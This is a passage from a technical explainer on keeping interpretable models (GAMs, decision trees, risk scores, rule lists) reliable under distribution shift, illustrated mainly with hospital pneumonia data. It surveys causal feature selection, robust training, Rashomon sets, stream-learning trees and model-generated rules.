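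The GA2M also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too get care sooner. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), the rule-learning program of the 1990s had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody knew of those problems. Reading a model reveals only the patterns it has learned, so someone who had read the old rules and removed the one about asthma might have thought the data were safe for training a network.

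Some graphs reveal a weakness caused by how the data was recorded. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of 0, because staff entered 0 when the rate was normal or when nobody had measured it. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. An expert who looks at the graph can foresee that if another hospital enters actual heart rates, most of its patients will fall in a range where the model had no data.

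Other patterns are harder to judge. The risk from age jumps slightly at 67, which Caruana and colleagues think might reflect retirement and a change of insurance. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, warns that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human, social or policy effects, which can disappear when the policy changes. But local treatment habits can also produce a smooth, medically plausible curve that an expert would have no reason to question.

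Testing on held-back patients from the same hospitals won't identify the bad patterns, because a model scores better for predicting that asthmatic patients will survive. As Caruana points out, the unedited model suits a health insurer, which presumably wants to predict outcomes under the care patients actually get. Only someone who knows what the model is for can tell that the pattern is an error, and correcting it will probably lower the model's measured accuracy.

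The expert also can't determine from the data what should replace the asthma graph. Setting it to zero treats asthma as harmless, but Caruana and colleagues say asthmatic patients have a much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. Part of the pattern may survive in related features, such as wheezing. If a developer drops asthma and retrains the model, the graphs of these features change and may take over some of asthma's effect.

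Inspection also gets harder as models grow. The same team built a GA2M with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was as accurate as boosted trees, but they examined it by looking at the top six terms for each of three patients, which could easily miss a bad pattern that affects other patients.

### Keeping only causal features

A developer who doesn't want to depend on an expert's eye could choose features by a general principle. Let $X_S$ be a set of features, and let $e$ and $e'$ be two environments, such as two hospitals. The set is invariant if

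$$p^{e}(y \mid x_S) = p^{e'}(y \mid x_S).$$

In theory, the relationship between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same under shift, provided that the data include all of those causes and the process producing the outcome doesn't change. The outcome's relationship to its consequences, such as the treatment a patient gets, may change. Nastl and Hardt (2024) explain in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* that a model based on the causes is therefore guaranteed to have the lowest worst-case error if a new environment can change the features by any amount.

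The lowest worst-case error is often not the lowest error. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, give an example that simplifies to

$$y = x + s\,r + \text{noise},$$

where $x$, $r$ and the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The effect of $x$ is stable, while that of $r$ has a strength $s$ that can change. During training, $s = 1$. A model that uses both features then has a mean squared error of $1 + (1-s)^2$ in a new environment, and a model that uses only $x$ has an error of $1 + s^2$.

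| Strength of $r$ in the new environment | Error with both features | Error with $x$ only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

Dropping the unstable feature helps only once its effect has fallen below half its original strength. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen (2024) similarly concludes that benchmarks are a suitable test of causal methods only if the misleading correlations reverse or weaken enough in the new data.

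Nastl and Hardt tested the principle on 16 prediction tasks, 14 of them from the TableShift benchmark. For each task, they picked a set of features that almost certainly influence the outcome and a wider set that arguably do. For diabetes, the first set had 4 of the 25 features, including sex, education and former smoking. The wider set had 17, adding features such as diet and obesity, which affect diabetes but people also change after a diagnosis. Nastl and Hardt then trained many kinds of model, mostly boosted trees and neural networks, on each set and on all the features.

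The models that used all features were the most accurate in every task, on both familiar and new domains, although in some tasks the differences were within the margin of error. They also had a significantly smaller shift gap than the causal models in seven tasks. In seven tasks, the causal features were so uninformative that the models largely predicted the most common outcome for everyone. This explains why the causal models had the smaller gap in one task, predicting deaths in hospital. Methods designed to find invariant relationships did no better than ordinary models trained on the wider causal set.

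Machlanski and colleagues reply that many of the supposedly causal features were not stable. In the income prediction task, for example, the relations of income to place of birth and race changed a great deal between regions, while many non-causal features hardly changed. Either the causal labels were wrong or unrecorded factors were interfering, so in their view the experiment shows that the theory's conditions didn't hold. Nastl and Hardt similarly accept the theory but doubt that its assumptions are realistic for ordinary tabular data. Both positions leave a developer with the same practical problem, because sound causal reasoning based on published research did not reliably find the stable features.

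### Why extra columns can help

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute these results to hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that affect both the features and the outcome. If $u$ is such a variable, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_u p(y \mid x, u)\, p(u \mid x).$$

Even when the first factor is the same everywhere, $p(y \mid x)$ will change if $u$ is more common in one place than in another.

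Suppose that among patients with the same recorded features, 40% of frail patients and 10% of the others die, but neither hospital records frailty. At the first hospital 20% of these patients are frail, so a model trained there predicts a risk of 16%. At the second hospital 60% are frail, and the true risk is 28%. Suppose the training data also had a column for whether the patient uses a walking stick, which 80% of frail patients and 10% of the others do. Using a stick doesn't cause death, but it is correlated with frailty, so the model would predict a risk of 30% for patients with a stick and about 12% for those without. Its average prediction at the second hospital would then be 21%, which is still too low, but the non-causal column would have removed over 40% of the error.

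Reddy and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, adding such informative columns reduces concept shift. Adding them also makes the features themselves differ more between environments, since the second hospital now differs in its number of walking sticks too. Their experiments on eight of the benchmark tasks support using every column only with qualifications. The table shows average accuracy in new environments.

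| | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |

Nearly all the improvement came from moving to the wider causal set. Adding the remaining columns improved XGBoost by 0.3 points and worsened the network by 0.5.

A rule list with five conditions can use very few such columns, so these findings seem to count against sparse models. Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of features for each task, and almost none did significantly better in the new domain than the full set. The exceptions all came from predicting whether pupils would answer a question correctly, and every one of them lacked the column naming the skill being tested, which is surely a cause of the outcome.

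But the causal sets were also small, so the comparison can't separate the effect of using only causes from the effect of using few features. In two intensive-care tasks, the causal sets had five of 7,491 features. A program that fits a sparse model picks features that predict well together, while Nastl and Hardt chose theirs by causal role or at random. Their results are a good reason not to discard a predictive feature merely because it isn't a cause, but they don't show how much accuracy a well-chosen short list would lose.

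A developer with data from several hospitals can test whether a feature is stable by leaving out each hospital in turn and checking whether the feature still helps there. A relation can still hold across all the hospitals in a study and fail at the next one. Causal reasoning is more useful when people know what is about to change. Nastl and Hardt name the prediction of pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a promising case, and the shift there is large and foreseeable.

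### Training for the worst case

If developers can predict the kind of change, they can train a model to withstand it. Moshkovitz and colleagues do this for small changes in the inputs, such as lactate readings that are 0.3 too high because of the new analyser. Such a change at the root of a decision tree can send a patient to a different subtree, but a risk score applies every question to every patient, so a changed answer only adds or removes that question's points.

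Their guarantee needs a stronger assumption about the data than $r$-separation, which only requires a gap between cases with different labels. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no features, and the label depends on whether the number of yeses is odd or even. These data are as well separated as yes-or-no data can be, but Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that a tree needs a size of more than 100,000 to beat guessing by ten percentage points.

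They therefore assume linear separability with a margin. With features scaled to run from −1 to 1 and labels $y$ of 1 or −1, there must be non-negative weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 and satisfy

$$y \sum_i w_i x_i \ge \gamma$$

for every case. (If a low value of some feature indicates a positive case, the developer first reverses its sign.) The margin $\gamma$ is the distance by which every case clears the boundary.

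With this assumption, single cut-offs carry useful information. Pick a feature at random with probability $w_i$, then pick a cut-off for it at random between −1 and 1, and predict a positive label for anyone above it. For a given case and feature, this is right with probability $(1 + y x_i)/2$. Averaged over the features, the probability is at least $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}$, so at least one fixed cut-off must be right that often on the whole dataset. A majority vote of $T$ cut-offs drawn in this way is wrong about any given case with probability at most $e^{-T\gamma^2/2}$. To get the error down to $\epsilon$, it is enough to take

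$$T = \frac{2}{\gamma^2}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

cut-offs. The developer doesn't know the weights in advance, so the algorithm of Moshkovitz and colleagues uses boosting. It repeatedly finds the best single cut-off, giving more weight to some cases than to others depending on how the earlier cut-offs did on them, and it needs a number of the same order, $O(\gamma^{-2}\log(1/\epsilon))$. The result is a risk score with one point per cut-off.

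The model tolerates changed inputs because the algorithm alters the data before training. It lowers every feature of every positive case by a small amount and raises every feature of every negative case by the same amount. Each condition has the form "this feature is at least so much" and adds a point when met, so raising an input can never lower the score. The alterations are therefore the most harmful changes of their size, and a score that classifies the altered case correctly also classifies the original case correctly after any change up to that size. Altering the data by $\gamma/2$ leaves a margin of $\gamma/2$, so the algorithm still works.

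In tests on 13 datasets, the scores had between 2 and 12 conditions on average, while ordinary decision trees had between 11 and 414 internal nodes. On 11 of the datasets, the scores tolerated changes at least as large as any of the other three methods did. They were also more accurate than ordinary trees on heart disease data, at 82% against 76%. But they reached only 79% on spam emails, compared with 92% for trees. On diabetes data they reached 65%, which a model would get by always predicting the more common label, so their robustness there has little value.

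*Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (Justin, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for training trees to withstand shifts between the training data and the data in use. The method allows for small errors in each patient's data. Suppose, for illustration, that a question about lactate classifies 82% of patients correctly and a question about age 80%, but a new analyser would reduce the lactate figure to 70% and leave the age figure unchanged. A program that maximises worst-case accuracy would choose the question about age. The hospital would lose two percentage points of accuracy if the analyser never arrived and gain ten if it did.

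With a whole tree and many possible shifts, the search is much harder. Justin and colleagues use constraint generation, in which a program finds the best tree for the shifts considered so far, looks for a shift that harms that tree more, adds it to the list and repeats the process. Compared with a conventionally trained optimal tree, their trees improved worst-case accuracy by up to 12.48% and average accuracy by up to 4.85%. These are the largest gains across several datasets and shifts, so a typical gain is smaller. Still, they show that a single tree can become more robust while keeping the form that makes it readable.

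### Keeping other models in reserve

Instead of making one model withstand everything, a hospital can keep alternatives from the Rashomon set of nearly optimal models. For a class of models $\mathcal F$, Hsu and colleagues define this set as

$$\hat{\mathcal R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal F : \hat L(f) + \lambda\,\Omega(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \lambda\,\Omega(\hat f) + \epsilon \},$$

where $\hat L$ is the average loss on the training data, $\Omega$ measures the size of the model, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for size, and $\hat f$ is the best model. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is usually one to three percentage points of accuracy.

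Such a set makes trees easier to edit. An expert can delete one graph from a GAM, but removing the question at the root of a tree leaves two disconnected subtrees. With the whole set available, the expert can instead look for a tree that performs nearly as well without using asthma. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds all the near-optimal trees of one useful type, in which the highest-risk patients on any path get their answer after the fewest questions. One reason for building it was that earlier methods gave experts a single model at a time, so every criticism meant retraining.

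If an attacker finds inputs that fool the hospital's tree, the hospital can also switch to a reserve tree without retraining. Hsu and colleagues show that the replacement's predictions must be sufficiently different, because two models' error rates on the altered data can't differ by more than the share of cases on which they disagree. If the first tree is wrong about 40% of the altered cases and the second agrees with it on 95% of them, the second is wrong about at least 35%. In the researchers' experiments, the small trees whose predictions differed most from the best tree's were generally the most accurate on the inputs that fooled it.

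Other models may escape an attack because it targets one particular model, but a natural shift has no target. If a hospital changes how it records lactate, the change harms every tree that uses lactate, and a reserve tree helps only if it relies on other variables. If a new disease brings in sicker patients, all the trees may fail together.

Somebody also has to choose the replacement. If the hospital has outcomes for 100 recent patients, the measured accuracy of one tree chosen in advance is within 14 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For the same confidence about 1,000 trees at once, the margin grows to 23 points, because the tree that scores best on those patients may have done so by chance.

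Keeping many models also creates a privacy risk. One small tree reveals little about the patients in its training data, but each further tree reveals slightly different information about them. Hsu and colleagues trained Rashomon sets on 100 records at a time, then used a program to try to reconstruct the records from up to 200 of the trees. The program made fewer errors when the trees differed more from each other, but those differences also make the trees useful as replacements. Hsu and colleagues suggest that organisations keep a varied set for internal use and disclose only a few models.

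A hospital that may switch to any of 1,000 trees is harder to audit, because the auditor has up to 16,000 leaves to read and the hospital has a legitimate reason not to publish them. The auditor could examine the trees in confidence, or the hospital could commit to five alternatives, which are few enough to read but give less protection.

### How large a shift do the guarantees allow?

Hsu and colleagues also prove that good models remain good under a small covariate shift. Let $D$ be the old distribution and $D'$ the new one, with losses between 0 and 1. They measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. If

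$$\mathrm{KL}(D \,\|\, D') \le \frac{\epsilon^2}{8},$$

then every model within $\epsilon/2$ of the best one on $D$ is within $\epsilon$ of the best one on $D'$. A divergence this small means that no group's share of the population changes by more than $\epsilon/4$. Each model's average loss therefore changes by at most $\epsilon/4$, and the difference between two models by at most $\epsilon/2$.

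With a tolerance of two percentage points, the divergence can be at most 0.00005. If 20% of a hospital's patients are over 75 and nothing else about the patients changes, the theorem covers an increase in that share to about 20.4%. Even with a tolerance of ten points, it covers an increase only to about 22%.

Real shifts are far larger. In Reddy and colleagues' eight tasks, the mutual information between the features and the environment was roughly 0.02 to 0.31. Mutual information is a different measure, but it can't exceed the largest divergence between any two environments. So in every task, at least one pair of environments differs by hundreds of times more than the theorem allows at a tolerance of two points. The models may still hold up, because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, based on the worst case. But a hospital can't rely on it for a shift of ordinary size. The theorem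 also compares each model only with the best one available after the shift, so it could hold even if all of them became much less accurate.

Hsu and colleagues also changed the data directly. When they modified 6% of the records, more than 80% of the models stayed in the set. For this comparison, they widened the tolerance by twice the share of changed records, or 12 percentage points. If the best tree is 80% accurate and the original tolerance was two points, a tree of the same size with 66% accuracy would still count as a member. The result is therefore more informative about whether a developer who reruns the search will find familiar models than about whether those models are good enough to use.

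The guarantee for risk scores has a similar problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues measured the margins of their 13 datasets after removing the cases that prevented a clean separation, which made up 35% of one dataset. The four largest margins, from 0.14 to 0.33, came from datasets in which every feature, or all but one, is a yes-or-no answer. With answers coded as 0 and 1, a margin of 0.33 guarantees tolerance for changes of up to about 0.17, so it doesn't cover even one wrongly recorded answer, which changes the input by 1. In the diabetes data, which consist of measurements, the margin was 0.0008. If blood glucose runs from 0 to 200 mg/dL, the guarantee covers errors of up to 0.08 mg/dL. By the formula above, a score for these data might need seven million conditions to reach 90% accuracy.

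The scores the algorithm produced were far smaller and often tolerated much larger changes than this. Developers can therefore use these methods, but they have to test a model's robustness to the shifts they expect, because the theorems cover so little. Neither theorem applies when the relation between inputs and outcome changes, as it would if a hospital began treating asthmatic patients at home. The pneumonia researchers could prepare for that change only because they knew why those patients had been surviving.

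## Can readable rules be rewritten as the data change?

Once a hospital starts treating asthmatic patients at home, a rule fitted to the old outcomes goes out of date. A program can revise the rule slightly with each batch of patients, or a large opaque model can write a new one from recent data. Both methods aim to keep the hospital's model readable as it changes, but a doctor who approved the January version may know little about the one in use in June.

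Haug, Broelemann and Kasneci (2022), in *Dynamic Model Tree for Interpretable Data Stream Learning*, therefore argue that the model must be simple at each step and that people must also be able to understand every update. They should be able to find out why the program split a node at a certain time, ideally from an explanation that points to a real-world event. "The new analyser reads 0.3 higher, so we raised the lactate cut-off by 0.3" would meet this requirement, but "The error rate rose, so we refitted the tree" would not.

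### Trees that grow case by case

An ordinary tree program needs all its data at once, but a Hoeffding tree learns from a stream, using each case once and then discarding it. Its leaves keep only counts of how often each feature value occurred with each outcome. At regular intervals, the program uses these counts to score possible questions, usually by information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the outcome.

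The best question so far may be ahead only by luck, so the program waits until its lead is large enough. As Assis, Barddal and Enembreck (2026), in *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift*, give the rule, a leaf splits on the best feature $X_a$ if its score $G$ exceeds that of the second-best feature $X_b$ by

$$G(X_a) - G(X_b) \ge \epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

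Here $n$ is the number of cases the leaf has received, $R$ is the range of the score (1 for information gain with two outcomes), and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. Suppose lactate scores 0.20, age scores 0.12, and $\delta$ is one in ten million. After 200 patients, $\epsilon$ is 0.20, so lactate's lead of 0.08 isn't enough. After about 1,260 patients, $\epsilon$ falls below 0.08 and the same lead is enough.

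If two questions are equally good, a leaf could go unsplit forever. The program therefore has a tie threshold, and it splits the leaf anyway once $\epsilon$ falls below that. With a threshold of 0.05, this happens after about 3,200 patients. Each new leaf starts counting from zero and reaches the same limit after another 3,200 patients of its own, so the tree can keep growing as long as patients arrive, even if nothing about them has changed.

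The basic version also never revisits a split. If a split near the root goes out of date, the program can only correct for it by adding more splits below. Haug and colleagues ran the basic version on SEA, an artificial stream of a million cases with three features and sudden changes. Between those changes, a cut-off on one weighted sum of the features separates the classes, apart from noise. The tree averaged 588 splits over the run.

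In theory, a Hoeffding tree is guaranteed to come arbitrarily close to the tree an ordinary program would build from all the data, but only if the data don't change. Even then, the guarantee relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent observations, and information gain isn't such an average. Haug and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly questioned this use of the inequality.

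One variant, the Extremely Fast Decision Tree, keeps counts at its inner nodes as well as its leaves. If another question beats the current one by $\epsilon$, the program replaces the split and discards the branch below it. Other variants prune branches that no longer fit the current data because, as *In-context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models* (2025) points out, incremental splitting alone doesn't prevent needless growth.

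Many variants rely on drift detectors, separate programs that monitor a measure such as the error rate and signal when it changes. After a warning, the learner may start growing a second tree in the background, which replaces the first once the drift is confirmed. The Hoeffding Adaptive Tree has detectors inside the tree and replaces only the affected branch. In the Local Adaptive Streaming Tree, a detector also determines when a leaf splits.

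A detector makes the updates harder to explain, because the auditor has to understand the detector as well as the tree. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) point out in *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* that most detectors show when the data changed but not where. An auditor who knows only that the error rate rose on 3 March can explain the date of an update but not its content. Detectors can also cause needless damage. In two of the tests by Haug and colleagues, an adaptive Hoeffding tree pruned branches near its root, and its performance temporarily collapsed.

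The most accurate stream learners usually combine many such trees. An adaptive random forest gives each tree two detectors, one for warnings and one for drift, and replaces trees one at a time. Assis and colleagues designed new trees for such ensembles. A person could read any one tree, but not the combined vote of a forest whose trees keep changing.

### A tree with a model at every node

The Dynamic Model Tree of Haug and colleagues does without Hoeffding's inequality and without drift detectors. Every node, including the inner ones, has its own small model, which in their version is a logistic regression. The program repeats four steps:

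1. It sends a new batch of patients down the tree and slightly adjusts the weights of every model they pass.
2. At each leaf, it estimates how much a split would improve the predictions.
3. At each inner node, it checks whether a different question, or no question at all, would do better than the branch now below it.
4. It changes the tree wherever the improvement is large enough.

The measure of improvement is the loss $L$, the negative log-likelihood, which is low when a model gave high probabilities to the outcomes that occurred. If $S$ is the set of patients who have reached a leaf, and a question would divide them into $C$ and $\bar C$, the gain from splitting is

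$$G_{\text{split}} = L(S) - L(C) - L(\bar C).$$

For example, if the leaf's loss is 400 and two separate models would have losses of 210 and 160, the gain is 30.

For an inner node with patients $I$, let $J$ run over the leaves below it. The gains from replacing the whole branch with one new question, or with a single leaf, are

$$G_{\text{replace}} = \sum_J L(J) - L(C) - L(\bar C), \qquad G_{\text{leaf}} = \sum_J L(J) - L(I).$$

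If both are positive and the second is at least as large, the program chooses the leaf, which gives the smaller tree.

These gains are meant to guarantee two properties. Consistency with parent splits means that a split never increases the estimated loss. Model minimality means that if a simpler version of the tree has the same loss, the program keeps it. Minimality also lets the tree adapt, because when a branch stops helping after a shift, the program replaces it with something smaller.

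In practice, both properties are weaker than they sound. Training two new models for every possible question would take too long, so the program estimates what one small adjustment of the existing weights would achieve on each side. Substituting this estimate into the first formula gives

$$G_{\text{split}} \approx \lambda \left( \frac{\|\nabla_C\|^2}{|C|} + \frac{\|\nabla_{\bar C}\|^2}{|\bar C|} \right),$$

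where $\lambda$ is the step size and $\nabla_C$ is the gradient, the direction and strength with which the patients in $C$ pull the weights. The gain is large when the two groups pull in different directions, for instance because age matters more for patients with high lactate. But it is never negative, so by this estimate every possible split is consistent, however useless.

Whether the tree changes therefore depends on the threshold, which Haug and colleagues derive from the Akaike information criterion, a measure that penalises a model for each extra parameter. A split needs a gain of at least $k - \ln\alpha$, where $k$ is the number of weights per model and $\alpha$ is a tolerance that they set at $10^{-7}$. With eight features and an intercept, the threshold is $9 + 16.1 = 25.1$, so the gain of 30 is enough. By the same calculation, merging two leaves into one needs a gain of about 7.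 A split that has become merely useless therefore stays in the tree, because removing it gives a gain of 0. Haug and colleagues accept that the tree is less strictly minimal because it would otherwise keep changing in response to noise.

They compared the method with other single trees on 13 streams, 10 of them real, testing on each batch before learning from it. The table shows averages over time and all streams. A higher F1 is better.

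| | F1 | Splits | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Model Tree | 0.78 | 18 | 290 |
| Basic Hoeffding tree | 0.70 | 189 | 378 |
| Hoeffding tree with naive Bayes leaves | 0.77 | 679 | 14,731 |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree (drift detectors) | 0.69 | 48 | 103 |
| Extremely Fast Decision Tree | 0.73 | 27 | 55 |
| FIMT-DD, an older model tree | 0.74 | 22 | 337 |

The Dynamic Model Tree had the best average F1 with the fewest splits, even though the count includes at least one extra split for each leaf that contains a model. Its clearest win was on Hyperplane, an artificial stream whose straight boundary slowly rotates. It scored 0.84 there with about 2 splits, while the basic Hoeffding tree scored 0.65 with 278. But its average lead is only 0.01 over the Hoeffding tree with naive Bayes leaves, which did better on electricity prices and forest cover. Haug and colleagues warn that they did not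 run significance tests, which are uncommon for streams because reshuffling the data would create artificial drift. They also tested two ensembles, which scored 0.76 and 0.77, but each had only three trees, so the comparison is weak evidence about large opaque models.

Counting only splits also makes the method look simpler than it is, because a reader has to understand a weighted sum at every leaf as well as the questions leading to it. The Extremely Fast Decision Tree had a fifth as many parameters as the Dynamic Model Tree. On a stream of network connections with 23 classes, the Dynamic Model Tree had 970 parameters on average, which is too many for anyone to keep in mind.

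The requirement that people understand each change is easier to meet for new splits than for weights. A new split has a specific reason, such as that dividing these patients by lactate reduces the loss from 400 to 370. An auditor can check that reduction, but it doesn't reveal whether the cause was a new analyser or a new disease. The weights change with every batch, without any threshold or stated reason, and each stream in the tests had about 1,000 batches. An auditor could plot each weight over time, but the weights of a misspecified model can also change just because a different mix of patients arrived.

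### Starting again from recent data

Hoeffding trees discard their cases because memory used to be scarce. Gower-Winter and Krempl argue that memory is often no longer scarce, and that refitting an ordinary tree on stored cases usually works better. On 24 real and partly real streams, they refitted trees from scratch every 50 cases. Trees fitted to the latest 500 cases ranked clearly above all the incremental trees, and as few as 250 cases were enough to beat them, even though the incremental trees learned from each outcome immediately. The incremental trees did better on three streams, including electricity prices and forest cover, where consecutive cases tend to have the same outcome. The Dynamic Model Tree wasn't tested, so how it compares with simple refitting is unknown.

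Their own method, the Time Neutralising Tree, chooses which old cases to keep. At each node, the program checks whether a case's date predicts its outcome better, by a set margin, than any ordinary feature does. If so, the program drops the older cases at that node whose outcomes don't resemble the recent ones. Suppose a new treatment arrived in March and changed outcomes only for patients with high lactate. The program would drop the older high-lactate cases and keep everyone else's. If the hospital returned to the old treatment, the program could use the dropped cases again. With a window of 500 cases, this method had the best average rank, 4.8, compared with 5.2 for ordinary trees with the same window.

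The filter also works for other models. On a version of Hyperplane, Gower-Winter and Krempl measured Cohen's kappa, which is agreement with the true labels beyond chance. An ordinary tree scored 0.38 when trained on the whole history and 0.73 after the filter removed outdated cases. A random forest went from 0.39 to 0.76 and a deep network from 0.39 to 0.75. On this stream, removing outdated cases raised kappa far more than replacing the readable tree with either opaque model.

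A record of the dropped cases would show an auditor the region where the data changed, which most drift detectors can't do. But the program then builds a new tree, whose splits may differ from the root down.

### When an opaque model writes the rule

The hospital could also use a network to produce a rule that then makes the decisions. In distillation, a developer trains a network, has it assign a probability to each case, and fits a small tree to those probabilities instead of the recorded outcomes. If one of three very similar patients died, the recorded outcomes are 0, 0 and 1, but the network might give all three a risk of about 20%, based on many other patients. The tree then has less noise to fit. A surrogate used only for explanation is fitted the same way, but the network still makes the decisions.

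With a distilled tree, the auditor can read everything that affects a decision but cannot see how the network arrived at its probabilities. This matters when the data change. If only the mix of patients changes, the network can label new patients before their outcomes are known, and the developer can use those labels to fit a tree that suits them. If the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, the network's labels still follow the old relation, and so does a new tree fitted to them.

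A single small rule may also be unable to reproduce what the network has learned. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, fitted one linear rule per dataset to the predictions of TabICLv2, a tabular foundation model. The rule was right 76.13% of the time on average across ten datasets. For each new case, they then fitted a second linear rule to the first one's errors on up to 400 training cases that the foundation model represents in a similar way. The sum of the two rules was right 89.90% of the time. In a larger test of 386 combinations of benchmark and dataset, it was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model.

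The combined weights produce the score, but every patient has a different rule. Blood pressure could have a weight of zero in a patient's rule and still affect the prediction by changing which 400 cases the program retrieves. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge this and add that two nearly identical patients can get quite different rules because the program retrieves different cases for them. They also tried fitting a fixed set of regional rules in advance, which an auditor could at least list. The program blends these rules for each case, but for 43.8% of real cases every weight in the blended rule was zero. Those predictions depended only on which regions were closest according to the foundation model.

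### Networks that output a GAM or a tree

Some networks produce a readable model directly, without a separate fitting step. Mueller, Siems and colleagues (2024) trained one such network, *GAMformer*, with 50.8 million parameters, on artificial tables. Given a new table, it divides each feature into 64 intervals and outputs a height for each interval in one pass. The heights form the curves of a GAM, which then makes predictions without the network.

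On the small datasets of an established benchmark, these GAMs ranked slightly above explainable boosting machines when both used only single features. With terms for pairs of features, they performed about as well as XGBoost. They predicted Californian house prices less accurately than boosting machines, with a typical error of about $68,000 compared with $58,000. The network also has trouble using tables more than twice as large as those it was trained on.

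The curves can reveal a pattern that is unlikely to hold in new data. In intensive-care data, Mueller and colleagues found a sharp drop in the risk of death at one value of a lung measurement. Somebody had probably filled in missing measurements with the average, and the unmeasured patients tended to be healthier. If another hospital measures everyone, sick patients can have that value too, and the model will underestimate their risk unless someone edits the curve first.

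An auditor can also follow updates to such a GAM fairly easily. A new table produces new curves, which the auditor can lay over the old ones, and no developer has chosen new settings in between. But the intervals depend on how common each value is, so the steps in a curve can move when the mix of patients changes, even if the disease hasn't. Mueller and colleagues report that the method tolerates wrong labels and unequal class sizes, but their main experiments don't test it on shifted data.

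MetaTree does the same for decision trees. In *Learning a Decision Tree Algorithm with Transformers*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2024) generated over ten million small trees with two conventional programs, one that picks the best question at each node and one that searches for the best whole tree. They trained the network first on the second program's trees, then on whichever program's tree predicted held-out cases better. Given up to 256 cases and 10 features, the network chooses the question at the root, divides the cases, and repeats this for each resulting group.

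MetaTree's trees of depth two were the best of five methods on 72 of 91 datasets that the network had not been trained on. When Zhuang and colleagues fitted 100 trees per dataset to different samples, the predictions of MetaTree's trees also varied less from sample to sample than those of either conventional program. For an auditor, this could mean fewer changes that are due only to chance.

It is harder to find out why MetaTree chose each question. A conventional program can show that lactate scored 0.20 and age 0.12, but MetaTree's choice comes from 12 layers of unnamed features. An auditor can still test whether the question is a good one, because the finished tree is an ordinary tree. MetaTree's main experiments, like GAMformer's, don't include shift, and Zhuang and colleagues cite evidence that networks that learn from examples in this way can fail on shifted data. *Empirical Evaluation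 of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* tested nine models on shifted data, but those models output predictions rather than trees or GAMs, so the results don't show how well a generated tree or GAM would perform after a shift.

### Weights that depend on the case

The linear rules of Eisenberg and colleagues belong to a larger family, varying-coefficient models, in which the weights depend on a context $c$:

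$$y = \sum_j \beta_j(c)\, x_j + \text{noise}.$$

The context might be a hospital, a date or a patient's medical history. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of such models. If the context is one of three hospitals, an auditor can print three lists of weights. If it is age, each weight becomes a curve. At the far end of the range, a network computes the weights from any context. In *The Contextual Lasso* (2023), a network outputs a linear rule with most weights set to zero. Each patient's rule is short, but how the network chose it is hidden.

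Even a short rule of this kind can mislead. Suppose $y = x^2$ and a network uses $x$ as both the context and the input. It can predict perfectly by giving $x$ a weight of $x$. For a patient with $x = 3$, the rule is $y = 3x$, so a reader would expect an increase of 0.1 in $x$ to raise $y$ by 0.3. But $y$ rises by 0.61, because the weight changes too.

The weights may not be unique either. If $y = x_1 x_2$, the network can put a weight of $x_2$ on the first feature and zero on the second, or a weight of $x_1$ on the second and zero on the first. Both choices give identical predictions but attribute them to opposite features. *Contextual Regression* (2017) warned that very different weights can predict about equally well. After an update, an auditor could find that the reasons given for every patient's prediction have changed although no prediction has. Yao and colleagues list both this problem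 and robustness under shift as open.

*Neural Additive Experts* (2026) offers a partial safeguard. Its model learns several curves for each feature and blends them according to context. A blend can't rise above the highest curve or fall below the lowest, so an auditor who plots the curves knows the limits of each feature's effect, even in contexts that never occurred in training. For example, a lactate of 4 might add between 0.4 and 0.9 to the risk score, whatever else is true of the patient. These limits hold only until the model is retrained, and an auditor can't tell from them whether a prediction is right.

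### Rules and code from language models

A language model can write readable rules or code, but these don't necessarily make the decisions. In *TabFM* (2026), the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash repeatedly writes programs that compute new columns for a table, and a frozen tabular foundation model predicts from those columns. This combination ranked first on two sets of benchmarks. An auditor can read how the code computes each column, but not how the foundation model uses it.

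In the reverse arrangement, the rule is readable but its inputs are opaque. Zhuang and colleagues tested MetaTree on 13 datasets in which every feature is a language model's yes-or-no answer to a question about a text. A hospital's tree might begin with "Does the note describe chest pain?" If the hospital switches to a newer language model, the answers can change while the tree stays the same, and an auditor who compared only the trees would miss the change.

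To avoid this, a developer can use a language model only while building the rule. Zhuang and colleagues cite Aug-imodels, which uses a language model while training a tree. A developer can also extract rules from other opaque models. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules* (2026) gives a foundation model various conditions and keeps those that make some other value highly probable. This produces a concise set of if-then rules that covers most or all of the data. These rules describe associations, so a developer would still have to select and order some of them to get a rule list that makes decisions.

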